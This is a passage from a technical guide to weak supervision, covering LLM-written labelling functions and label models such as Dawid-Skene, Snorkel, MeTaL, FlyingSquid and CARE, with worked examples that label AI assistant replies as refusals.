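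### Adding small classifiers to the generated functions

Expona, the system in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, is designed to cover cases that keywords miss. GPT-4.1 writes keyword rules, which make up only about a third of the functions. The rest are small classifiers that Expona trains on a hand-labelled seed set, about 1.5% of the data. Some use word frequencies and others use numerical representations of meaning from an existing language model. Each classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, which Expona sets to favour precision over coverage. Expona then discards any function whose accuracy is less than 90% of that of the best function of its type, and generates more, up to a limit of 20 per type.

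Over 11 tasks, Expona labelled 98.9% of examples on average and produced more accurate labels than DataSculpt and Alchemist, the system from *The ALCHEmist*. The tests did not compare it with human-written functions, but they did include a classifier trained on the seed set alone, with no labelling functions. The end models trained on Expona's labels beat this classifier by 16 F1 points on YouTube spam and 11 on financial comments, but by about 4 points or less on the other nine tasks. On ChemProt, Expona's F1 of 0.365 was about double Alchemist's 0.178, but the classifier trained on the 241 seed examples reached 0.355.

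DataSculpt did worse than this classifier on 10 of the 11 tasks, and Alchemist did worse on 7. A rival group ran both systems, so the exact margins should be treated with some caution. Still, a team with a few hundred gold labels should try training on them directly before generating any functions.

Some of Expona's other test results are useful for teams using any system. Letting functions abstain raised the end model's F1 on YouTube spam from 0.78 to 0.87. On a task with 18 types of user request, going from 20 to 40 functions of each type increased coverage but made the labels worse. A stronger generator helped only a little on film reviews, where F1 was 0.756 with GPT-5 and 0.717 with the much smaller Gemma3-4B, though only a third of the functions changed. Expona's worst results were on rare classes, where the seed set has only a handful of examples.

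### Repairing functions with a few gold labels

A team can also use gold labels to repair functions instead of discarding them. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) describes RuleCleaner, a system that automates this and needs at most 150 gold labels. It first finds the smallest set of votes to change so that every gold example gets enough votes, enough of those votes are correct, and every function is accurate enough. It then adds word checks to the functions until they cast the changed votes.

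For example, one function votes "positive" on any product review containing "star" or "stars", so it mislabels a review that begins "one star". RuleCleaner adds a check that makes the function vote "negative" if the review contains "one". Another function, written by a language model, marks text messages as legitimate if they contain words such as "call", "message" or "buy". Several of these words are common in spam, and RuleCleaner corrected the function's votes.

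RuleCleaner's repairs improved the combined labels on eight of nine tasks when a version of GPT-4 had written the functions. They did the same for functions from Witan, an older tool that proposes simple rules for a person to select and label. Before the repairs, GPT-4's functions gave more accurate labels than Witan's on only three of the nine tasks. Li, Gilad and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's functions with fully human-written ones.

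A team has to check more examples than it uses as gold labels, because half of the gold examples were ones that the label model had got wrong, and the team has to find these first. If the combined labels are 80% accurate, the team has to check about 375 random examples to find 75 errors.

Much of the improvement also depends on the label model. Across the test tasks, repairs raised accuracy from 54% to 69% with MeTaL, a successor to the original Snorkel model, and from 57% to 67% with Dawid and Skene's method, but only from 68.5% to 69.0% with majority vote. A team using MeTaL could have gained almost as much by switching to majority vote without repairing the functions.

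Repairs also make functions harder to read. A simple keyword function has one check, but after repair with 20 gold labels, the average function for news topics had about eight, and with 40 labels it had about 14. Li, Gilad and colleagues argue that the functions don't seem to be overfitting, because the number of checks grew more slowly than the number of labels. But eight checks fitted to 20 examples could easily include some that work only by chance, so the repaired functions need testing on fresh gold labels.

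### Prompted labelling functions

A prompted function consists of a question with a slot for the example and a label map that turns the answer into a vote. The label map is a function M: S → Y ∪ {∅}, where S is the set of possible answers, Y is the set of labels, and ∅ again stands for an abstention. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) gives the question "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" The label map turns "yes" or "true" into a vote for spam and every other answer into an abstention.

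The refusal team might use three questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant itself decline to do something? | refusal | abstain |
| Does the reply contain what the user asked for? | not refusal | abstain |
| Does the reply change the subject? | refusal | abstain |

The word "itself" is there to handle the shopkeeper story. The team has to put both the user's request and the reply in the prompt, because the second question depends on both. If a reply does half the task and declines the rest, the first two questions may both get a "yes", and the label model then has to resolve the conflicting votes.

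Smith and colleagues took tasks from WRENCH, rewrote the human-written code functions as yes/no questions, and put them to GPT-3 and to T0++, an openly available model. They combined the votes with Snorkel and trained an end model. It scored 20.2 percentage points higher on average than asking the language model directly for the label ("Is this comment spam?"). They also report this gain as a 19.5% reduction in errors. The two figures are hard to reconcile because a relative reduction is normally the larger number, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. With T0++, the gain over the original code functions was 7.1 points.

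Their explanation is that the models could answer simple questions relevant to the label but could not combine the answers. The mistakes on different questions were usually only weakly correlated, as a label model requires. Both findings come from models that had trouble with complex instructions. A current model can follow a page of labelling rules in one prompt, so splitting the task into several questions may now help much less.

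Li and colleagues, in their review of earlier work for DALL, describe a method by Su and colleagues that uses the similarity between prompts to learn which prompted functions depend on each other. If two prompts are close paraphrases, agreement between their votes is weak evidence that either vote is right.

*SALUS* (2026) applies labelling functions to the output of several AI agents to find wrong answers in benchmarks that test whether a system can turn a plain-English question into a database query. Some functions check whether queries return consistent results, some check the structure of the query, and some check whether the query matches the intent of the question. None of these is reliable enough alone, so a label model combines them into a probability that the benchmark's answer is correct. Ordinary code suits the first two kinds of check, but judging whether a query matches the question's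 intent needs a language model.

### When the generator has been fine-tuned

A team might want to generate functions with a model it has already fine-tuned (trained further) on its own data, but there seems to be no published test of how fine-tuning affects the functions. Codex is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on code, and the Llama 2 chat models are fine-tuned for dialogue, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues compared these models with their original versions. Guan and colleagues suggest that specialised models might write better biomedical functions, but did not try any. A direct test would give the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the resulting functions on the same gold labels.

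The main risk is that every function a language model writes will share the model's blind spots. This already happens with general-purpose models. DataSculpt's labels had an F1 of zero on three of ChemProt's rarer relations, because its functions did not effectively cover those relations. Fine-tuning could plausibly add more blind spots. A model trained to refuse in one particular style might list only its own stock phrases when asked for signs of a refusal, and a model trained to avoid offensive language might leave slurs out of a function meant to detect hate speech. The same risk would apply to program judges, which score a language model's answers.

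An accuracy filter won't find these omissions, because a function that misses an unusual refusal abstains, and accuracy leaves out abstentions. Reading the code also helps less than usual, because a missing keyword is harder to notice than a wrong one. A more reliable check is to measure coverage on gold-labelled examples, separately for each class and for recognisable groups within a class, such as refusals without an apology. Adding functions from a second model may fill some of the gaps, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are individually accurate. Functions written by people who have read the uncovered examples are a better source of variety.

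## Combining the votes when functions err independently

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine the votes. If the functions err independently and are equally accurate, and the classes are equally common, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining answers from several language models, includes a short proof of this. When accuracies differ, a rule that gives more weight to the more accurate functions can make fewer mistakes than majority vote.

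"Independently" here means conditionally independent given the true label. For example, once we know that the Canberra reply is not a refusal, learning that the length rule got it wrong doesn't help us guess whether the older classifier did too. Real functions often break this assumption, but the methods are easiest to follow when it holds.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose three functions vote on whether each reply is a refusal, and they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whatever the true label. Half the replies are refusals. On one reply, the first function votes "refusal" and the other two vote "not refusal".

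If the reply is a refusal, the first function is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is not a refusal, the same votes have probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of a refusal is therefore 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or 0.49. Majority vote returns "not refusal" by two votes to one, which looks fairly confident even though the two labels are almost equally probable.

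The same calculation works with odds. The first vote contributes odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favour of a refusal. The other two contribute 4 × 2.33, or 9.33, against. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts

ln(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the function's accuracy. The three weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, and the label with the larger total wins. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known, the errors are independent and the classes are balanced, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount.

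In this example the weights never change which label wins, because the two weaker functions together just outweigh the first. They would if the first function were more than about 90.3% accurate. The weights do change the soft label. The winning label has a probability of 99% when all three functions agree, 94% when only the third dissents, and 51% when only the first dissents.

Under this rule, it takes about 40 independent functions that are each 60% accurate to match the accuracy of one that is 90% accurate. A function that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A function that is right less often than that gets a negative weight, so its "refusal" vote counts as evidence that the reply is not a refusal.

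The formula gives a function with no observed errors an infinite weight, so that function overrules all the others. This can easily happen when a team has few labels, as with the "check out" function that was right 22 times out of 22. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, a − ½, which is always finite. However, one excellent function can then no longer outvote several mediocre ones. With these weights, the first function would lose to the other two even if it were 99% accurate.

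### Learning accuracies from agreement

Without true labels, a team can't measure these accuracies directly, but it can estimate them from how often the functions agree.

A vote or true label of "refusal" counts as +1, and "not refusal" counts as −1. A function's vote multiplied by the true label is then +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. The function's edge is the average of this product. For a function with accuracy a, the edge is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. A coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect function an edge of 1. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

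Measuring a function's edge directly requires true labels, but multiplying two functions' votes together does not. The product is +1 when the votes agree and −1 when they disagree. Multiplying both votes by the true label doesn't change their product, because the label times itself is always 1. The average product of two votes therefore equals the average of (first vote × label) × (second vote × label). If the functions err independently and each is equally accurate on both classes, this average equals the product of their edges.

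Suppose the label matrix gives these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

With e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three edges, the table gives three equations:

e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32, e₂e₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels e₂ and e₃. This leaves e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first function's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The same steps give e₂ = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%, so the calculation recovers all three accuracies without using any true labels.

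Estimating the functions' accuracies from how often they agree requires three functions, because two give only one equation for two unknowns. If two functions agree 74% of the time, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, but they could equally be 98% and 75%. A third function adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies.

The label model also has to make an extra assumption, usually that the functions are better than chance on average. Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 have the same pairwise products as edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but they describe functions that are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Agreement rates therefore can't distinguish functions that are mostly right from functions that are mostly wrong by the same margin, and choosing the wrong solution would reverse every label.

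Agreement rates measured on few examples give poor accuracy estimates. With about 120 shared examples, the average for a pair of functions on the 2016 news task, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. If the second and third functions agreed 66% of the time instead of 62%, the first function's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%. If they agreed 58% of the time, it would rise to 99%, and the function's weight would more than double. With 10,000 shared examples, a typical error would move the estimate by only about 1 point.

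### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene designed their 1979 method for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact and some get it wrong. It uses whole rows of votes instead of pairs, and it lets a function be good at recognising one class and bad at another.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. It has two sets of unknowns. The prevalence π(k) is the share of examples that truly belong to class k. The error matrix θ(j, k, l) is the probability that function j votes for class l when the true class is k. If functions vote independently given the true class, the probability of the votes y₁, y₂, … on one example is

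Σₖ π(k) × θ(1, k, y₁) × θ(2, k, y₂) × …

The method looks for the prevalences and error matrices that make the whole label matrix as probable as possible. This seems circular. With the true labels, anyone could count each function's errors, and with the error matrices, anyone could infer the labels, but the team has neither. Expectation-maximisation gets around this by alternating between the two:

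1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how common each class is and how each function votes on each class. An example that is 70% likely to be a refusal counts as 0.7 of a refusal and 0.3 of another reply.
3. Use those counts to recalculate the class probabilities for each example. For each class, multiply its prevalence by the probability of every vote, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
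4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the three functions above, with enough replies to make sampling noise negligible, the estimated accuracies go like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one update | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three updates | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

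The first row shows why agreement with the majority is a poor measure of a function's accuracy. It makes the weaker functions look too accurate, because their own votes help decide the majority. The updates remove most of this bias quickly but then approach the true values slowly, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

No update in the fitting process makes the observed votes less probable, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Zhao et al. (2011) warn that the result depends heavily on the starting values and object that the model has too many parameters. With ten classes, each function's error matrix has 90 free parameters, so 20 functions need 1,800.

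Pullin and colleagues note that the method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 when data are thin. An estimate of 0 means that a single vote can rule out a class, however the other functions vote. Their software avoids this with a prior that roughly amounts to adding eight imaginary votes per class for each function, 60% of them correct. If a function has voted correctly on five out of five known refusals, its estimated accuracy on refusals becomes (5 + 4.8)/(5 + 8), or 75%, instead of 100%.

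### The 2016 model and its theorem

The basic model that Ratner and colleagues used in 2016 has only two numbers per function. Function i votes on an example with probability βᵢ, and when it votes it is right with probability αᵢ. Both numbers are the same for every class, and the two classes are equally common. The probability of a row of votes together with a true label is then ½ multiplied by one factor per function:

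- βᵢαᵢ if the function votes for the true label
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes for the other label
- 1 − βᵢ if it abstains

The phrase list abstains on the Canberra reply, so it contributes a factor of 1 − β whether or not the reply is a refusal. This factor cancels when we compare the two labels, as do the other functions' β values, which leaves the odds of 0.26 to 1 calculated earlier. In this model, an abstention is therefore not evidence for either label.

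Since the true label is unknown, the probability of the row is the sum of its probabilities under the two labels. Training searches for the α and β values that make the observed rows as probable as possible. Ratner and colleagues do this by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the values slightly after each example.

They also proved that data programming learns from unlabelled data at the same rate as ordinary training learns from labelled data. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the error takes about four times as many examples in either case. The difference is that the extra examples need no hand labels and the number of functions can stay fixed. The theorem has three main conditions:

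- The model of the functions is right. Some choice of α and β must reproduce the true frequencies of every combination of votes and label, which requires conditional independence.
- The votes carry everything that the end model's features reveal about the label. For someone who knows how the functions voted, those features would be no further help.
- The procedure that trains the end model comes close to the best result possible on the labels it receives.

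The second condition is hard to reconcile with the reasons for training an end model. Under this condition, the text of reply 5, which got no votes, could give no further clue that it is a refusal, yet the end model is trained partly to learn from such clues. The theorem shows that a model can learn despite noisy labels, but it doesn't explain how an end model can do better than the votes it learned from.

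The version of the theorem in the main text assumes at least 2,000 functions, each voting on 30% to 50% of examples with an accuracy of 80% to 90%. The group's own systems had at most 146 functions. An appendix gives a more general theorem for any number of functions. With 2,000 functions, the main-text version requires about 313,000 examples to guarantee a typical error of 10 percentage points in the estimated accuracies, and about 40 million for 1 point. These are worst-case guarantees, and a team may need far less data. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks as data is added than for predicting how many examples a team will need.

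### Matrix completion

The 2016 group used repeated random sampling to fit models in which functions depend on each other, which was slow. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, replaced the sampling with matrix algebra. This method, the one behind MeTaL, has four steps:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the votes, which records how each pair of functions varies together.
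2. Invert the matrix. If the true label had its own row and column, the inverse would contain a zero for every pair of conditionally independent functions. Because the label is missing, the entry for functions i and j is −zᵢzⱼ instead, where zᵢ depends on how closely function i follows the true label.
3. Find the z values whose products best fit these entries. This is the same kind of problem as finding edges from their products.
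4. Combine the z values with the covariance matrix and the class balance to get each function's covariance with the true label, and from that its accuracy.

For the three functions above, the covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 elsewhere. The corresponding entries of the inverse are −0.59, −0.30 and −0.13, which give z values of 1.18, 0.50 and 0.25. Step 4 turns these into 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which match the edges from the agreement calculation.

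The extra algebra has no benefit when there are only three independent functions. With more functions, it lets step 3 leave out pairs that the team knows to be dependent, provided enough independent pairs remain. Once the program has calculated the covariance matrix, the running time does not depend on the number of examples. The method assumes that the team has the right list of dependencies, knows or can estimate the class balance, and has functions that are better than chance on average.

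### The triplet method

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the agreement calculation directly. To find a function's edge, the paper's system, FlyingSquid, takes two other functions that are conditionally independent of it and of each other, and solves the three equations. It repeats this with every suitable pair of partners and takes the mean or median of the results. In a set of ten independent functions, each one has 36 possible pairs of partners. In the paper's tests, using arbitrary single triplets instead of averaging lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

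FlyingSquid records an abstention as 0. Suppose a function votes on 40% of replies and is right on 90% of those. Its vote times the true label is +1 on 36% of replies, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.32. Dividing by the coverage of 0.4 gives the edge of 0.8. When Fu and colleagues replaced abstentions with random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points, so forcing functions to guess is a bad idea.

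The triplet method is fast because it solves equations instead of searching for the best fit. On the marriage task it took 0.017 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for the 2018 method. The difference hardly matters to a team that labels its data once. It matters more when a team wants to keep updating its label model as new data arrive, or for video, where models that link neighbouring frames took around four minutes and FlyingSquid took less than half a second.

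Functions close to chance can make the estimates unreliable because the calculation divides by the product of two edges. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the fifth power of one over the smallest edge. If the weakest function is 55% accurate instead of 60%, the smallest edge is halved and the bound is 32 times larger. This is a worst case, and taking a median limits the error, but it is a reason to be wary of Snorkel AI's advice to "toss in" any rule that beats chance.

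The 2016 and 2018 guarantees hold only if the model of the functions is exactly right. Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows the model to be wrong but adds a penalty for the mismatch. The penalty is 2√(2D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's label probabilities are from the true ones. More unlabelled data doesn't reduce the penalty, which is large even for small mistakes. If the true probability of a refusal is 50% and the model gives 43%, D is about 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.28, when the largest possible loss is 1.

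### Unbalanced classes

Refusals are rarely half of all replies. If they are 10%, the odds of a refusal before any votes are 1 to 9, and the label model has to multiply the odds from the votes by 1/9. The near-tie of 9 to 9.33 then becomes a 10% chance of a refusal. If the function that is 90% accurate votes "refusal" and the others abstain, the chance of a refusal is 50%. That function is right 90% of the time overall, but only half of its "refusal" votes are correct, because there are nine times as many ordinary replies for it to get wrong.

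Teams can't find the class balance by counting majority votes. With the three functions above, majority vote is right 90.2% of the time. If 10% of replies are refusals, majority vote catches most of them but mislabels 9.8% of the other replies, so it labels about 18% of all replies as refusals. A small hand-labelled sample gives a better estimate. Ratner and colleagues also show in the 2018 paper how to estimate the balance from how often three independent functions cast each combination of votes. Counts from pairs of functions are not enough, because many class balances can fit them.

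Many functions also behave differently on the two classes. Suppose the phrase list votes "refusal" on 500 of 1,000 refusals (50%) and on 90 of 9,000 other replies (1%), so it is 50 times as likely to vote on a refusal. A vote then raises the odds of a refusal from 1:9 to about 5.6:1, a probability of 85%. An abstention roughly halves the odds.

The 2016 model can't represent a function that only ever votes for one label, because it assumes that a function is as likely to vote on items of one class as on items of the other. The basic triplet method makes the same assumption. Dawid and Skene's model can represent such a function if the team treats "abstain" as another possible answer in the error matrix. The 2018 method gives each function a separate parameter for each label it uses. Ratner and colleagues say that people write one-label functions more often than any other kind, and that modelling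 them properly added 2.8 points of accuracy on average.

### More than two labels

With K equally common classes, the weight of a vote becomes ln((K − 1)a / (1 − a)) if a function's wrong votes are spread evenly over the other classes. This follows from the formula in *Beyond Majority Voting*. A function that is 40% accurate would be worse than chance with two classes, but with ten its weight is ln(9 × 0.4/0.6), or 1.79, the same as that of a two-class function that is 86% accurate. Agreement is stronger evidence with ten classes because functions that err are unlikely to choose the same wrong class out of nine.

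A function's wrong votes often favour some classes over others. A function that sorts news articles, for example, is more likely to confuse business with technology than with sport. Dawid and Skene's error matrices can represent this, but only if there are enough examples of each class to estimate all the entries. The 2018 method keeps the assumption that wrong votes are spread evenly, so that it has fewer numbers to estimate. FlyingSquid handles several classes by repeating the two-class calculation for each class in turn, treating that class as positive and all the others as negative.

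### A label model trained in advance

All of these label models must be fitted again for each new dataset. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural network once, on artificial data. The network can then take a new label matrix of any size and return labels in a single pass.

Their method doesn't specify how votes depend on the true label. It assumes only that, on examples of each class, more than half of the functions vote for the right label more often than the wrong one. For a given label matrix, many possible sets of true labels satisfy this assumption. If all of these sets are equally likely, the best estimate under squared error is their average. This average is infeasible to calculate directly because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of examples.

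Wu and colleagues therefore train the network to approximate the average. They generate a matrix of random votes and a random list of true labels, and keep the pair only if it satisfies the assumption. About one pair in five does. They prove that a network trained on enough of these pairs approaches the average. The network's design ensures that reordering the labelling functions doesn't change the labels it produces. On 14 real datasets, the network was on average 1.4 points more accurate than the best earlier method.

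The assumption fails if every function votes for only one label. A function that only votes "refusal" can't beat chance on replies that are not refusals, because it never votes for the right label there. The functions that vote "refusal" and those that vote "not refusal" can't both be more than half of the set. The network will still return labels for such a matrix, but the argument that they are close to optimal no longer applies.

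## Combining the votes when functions share errors

Label models treat agreement between labelling functions as a sign of accuracy, but functions can also agree because they make the same mistakes. When that happens, a label model can do worse than a plain majority vote.

### How copies distort the accuracy estimates

Suppose the refusal team has one good function that is 90% accurate and a keyword rule that is 70% accurate. A colleague adds the same keyword rule under another name. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with the good function 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

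The average product of votes is therefore 1 for the two copies and 0.32 for the good function with either copy. The agreement calculation for independent functions then gives

e(good)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024, e(copy)² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32 = 1.

The edges are 0.32 and 1, so the estimated accuracies are 66% for the good function and 100% for the copies. The 66% is the rate at which the good function agrees with the copies, so the estimates are the same as if the copies' vote were the true label.

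The label model's combined labels match the copies' votes on every reply, so 70% of them are correct. Majority vote is no more accurate here, because the copies outvote the good function. But the label model also assigns its labels full certainty, so the end model can't give the wrong ones less weight.

Functions that share only some of their errors can also cause this. The table shows the effect as two 70% functions share more of their errors while the good function stays independent of both.

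| How often the two 70% functions agree | Estimate for the good function | Estimate for each 70% function |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 90% | 70% |
| 66% | 78% | 78% |
| 79% | 71% | 88% |
| 100% (copies) | 66% | 100% |

An extra eight percentage points of agreement is enough to make all three functions look equally good.

Adding functions doesn't always improve the labels. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues describe five identical functions that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the others 50%. This happens because the model is fitted to make the whole label matrix as probable as possible. Treating the identical functions' vote as the truth fits their five columns perfectly, while treating the real labels as the truth fits the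 other five columns slightly less well. In both cases, the remaining five columns are left to chance. The resulting labels are right only half the time, whereas majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right about 74% of the time.

Real projects produce milder versions of this. Ratner and colleagues saw users write functions with similar text patterns, or functions that drew on overlapping databases. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a project where every function that read the words of a sentence had a matching function that read their dictionary forms. The two were often identical, and the duplication significantly reduced performance. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random function to the chemical and disease task, which increased the independent model's confidence that the copies were accurate.

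One warning sign of shared errors is that different triplets give different estimates for the same function. Suppose the team adds a fourth, independent function that is 80% accurate. The estimate for the good function is still 66% when it is grouped with both copies, but 90% when it is grouped with one copy and the new function. Taking the median over all triplets corrects the estimate for the good function. The copies still get 100%, because two of the three triplets for each copy include the other copy. If the team skips every triplet that contains both copies, all the estimates are correct. This wouldn't work with only the original three functions, because their one triplet contains both copies.

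### Declaring dependencies

The 2016 version of data programming already let people declare which functions depend on each other. Ratner and colleagues gave four common types, illustrated here with refusals:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Two functions nearly always give the same output | Two phrase lists with most of their phrases in common |
| Fixing | One function votes only where another does, and corrects its mistakes | A function that votes "not refusal" when the stock phrase is inside quotation marks |
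| Reinforcing | One function votes only where another does, and confirms its correct votes | A function that votes "refusal" when the reply opens with the stock phrase |
| Exclusive | Two functions do not vote on the same example | One rule for replies under 20 words and another for replies over 150 |

The model makes the probability of a row of votes and a true label proportional to

exp(θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …),

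where each h describes something about the row and each θ is a strength that the model learns. For a similar pair, h is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A large θ then explains why the functions agree without implying that they are accurate. A fixing pair gets two terms. One makes it less probable that the correcting function votes alone, and the other makes it more probable that it is right where its partner is wrong.

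Declaring dependencies between functions raised F1 by 2.3 points on the 2016 disease-mention task, which had 12 functions. With 100 functions, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. Ratner and colleagues later found that users struggled to specify dependencies by hand, partly because the dependencies change whenever someone edits a function. They also vary with the data, since two text patterns may match the same sentences in one collection and different sentences in another.

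### Learning dependencies from the votes

Bach and colleagues' method finds dependencies without true labels. It predicts each function's votes from the other functions' votes, averaging over the possible true labels. A penalty pushes the strength of every dependency towards zero, and the method keeps only the dependencies whose strength stays above a threshold. For 100 functions this takes 15 seconds, while fitting every possible correlation takes over 40 minutes.

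On three text-extraction tasks, the learned dependencies raised F1 by 2.6, 1.3 and 0.6 points. The largest gain was on a disease-tagging task with 233 functions, many of which looked up the same parts of one medical database.

Ratner and colleagues pooled all 125 functions that participants in the Snorkel user study wrote for the marriage task, many of them probably redundant. As the researchers lowered the threshold for including a dependency, the number of dependencies grew slowly and then sharply. Stopping just before the sharp increase gave labels with an F1 of 56.6, within a point of the best setting, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's functions. On the chemical and disease task, lowering the threshold too far made the labels worse.

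Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, start from the inverse covariance matrix that MeTaL also uses. For independent functions i and j, its entry is −zᵢzⱼ. A dependent pair breaks this pattern, so the method splits the matrix into two parts:

Σ⁻¹ = K − zzᵀ.

The term zzᵀ is the pattern that the hidden true label creates, and K holds the direct dependencies. The method assumes that most pairs of functions are independent, so it looks for a K with few nonzero entries off its diagonal. The table gives the F1 of end models trained on each method's labels.

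| Task | Functions | Majority vote | Independent model | Bach and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tumours in X-rays | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Film genres | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The dependencies it found among the tumour functions make sense, because one group of three functions measured how sharp the tumour's edge is and another group of three measured the tumour's shape.

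The theory doesn't cover these results, though. Varma and colleagues' proof that the split has a unique answer requires at least 41 functions, even when conditions are ideal and each function depends on at most one other. None of the four tasks has that many. The photograph task has three, so three accuracies and a dependency have to be worked out from only three agreement rates. Many combinations would fit, and the method's penalties determine which one it returns. This evidently worked here, but a team shouldn't count on it working elsewhere.

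When the functions are code, their source code can also provide evidence of dependencies, and Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a method that uses it to infer them. This makes a shared keyword list easy to find, even if the two functions that use it rarely vote on the same example.

### When modelling dependencies makes things worse

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, tested the effect of modelling many dependencies that all seem sensible. They wrote 135 functions for film reviews, each checking for a word or pair of words, and used 85 functions to tell biographies of professors from those of teachers. They deliberately included pairs such as "worth" and "not worth", where the longer phrase should correct the shorter one.

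They then used the true labels to rank the dependencies and added the strongest first. Real teams don't have these labels, so they couldn't choose dependencies as well. Even so, modelling 5 or 15 dependencies on film reviews raised the end model's AUC by less than half a point. Modelling more than a handful lowered it, by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other, compared with ignoring dependencies. Dependencies learned with Bach and colleagues' method also made the end models worse.

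Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the functions were already close to independent, and that a model with more parameters needs more data. They prove that the extra terms can change a soft label by at most half the total change in the functions' accuracy weights plus a quarter of the total strength of the dependencies. This limit rises with each added dependency, so the error can be larger.

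These results are compatible with the earlier gains. Varma and colleagues found small groups of functions that measured nearly the same thing, while Rühling Cachay and colleagues kept adding weaker and more complicated relations. A team should delete obvious copies and perhaps model a few strong correlations. It should then compare the result with the independent model on some gold labels, as Rühling Cachay and colleagues also recommend.

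### CARE and hidden shared causes

Some shared errors have a single cause that affects many functions. For example, if several language models score an assistant's answers, they may all give higher scores to longer ones. Describing this with pairwise dependencies would take a link between almost every pair of models. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the shared cause as a hidden variable in its statistical model of the votes.

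In CARE, each answer has a true quality Q and one or more hidden causes C, called confounders, such as length or style. The language models, called judges, give scores that depend on both. Some judges may also have direct links to each other. The method first estimates the inverse covariance matrix of the scores, Θ, which the model says should have the form

Θ = S − L.

S holds the direct links and is sparse, meaning mostly zeros. L holds the effects of the hidden variables. If quality were the only one, L would be the single pattern zzᵀ from Varma and colleagues' method. Each confounder adds another pattern of the same kind, so L has low rank, meaning that it is a sum of only a few such patterns. CARE finds the S and L that minimise

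½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖*).

The first term measures how badly the two parts fit the data. The others penalise direct links and hidden variables, and γ and τ set the size of the penalties.

CARE then separates quality from the confounders, using one of two variants. CARE-SVD breaks L into its component patterns, takes the strongest as quality, and uses it to weight the judges. But correlations between pairs of judges don't determine the patterns uniquely. A "quality" pattern and a "length" pattern can produce the same L as two mixtures of quality and length.

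CARE-SVD resolves this by assuming that the patterns are orthogonal, which holds, for example, if each judge responds to only one hidden variable. This assumption is strong, because it fails if every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors, provided the patterns differ enough in strength.

CARE-Tensor uses triples of judges instead of pairs. In its basic form, quality and the confounder each have two values, which gives four combinations, such as "good and long". The method works as follows:

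1. Use S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups.
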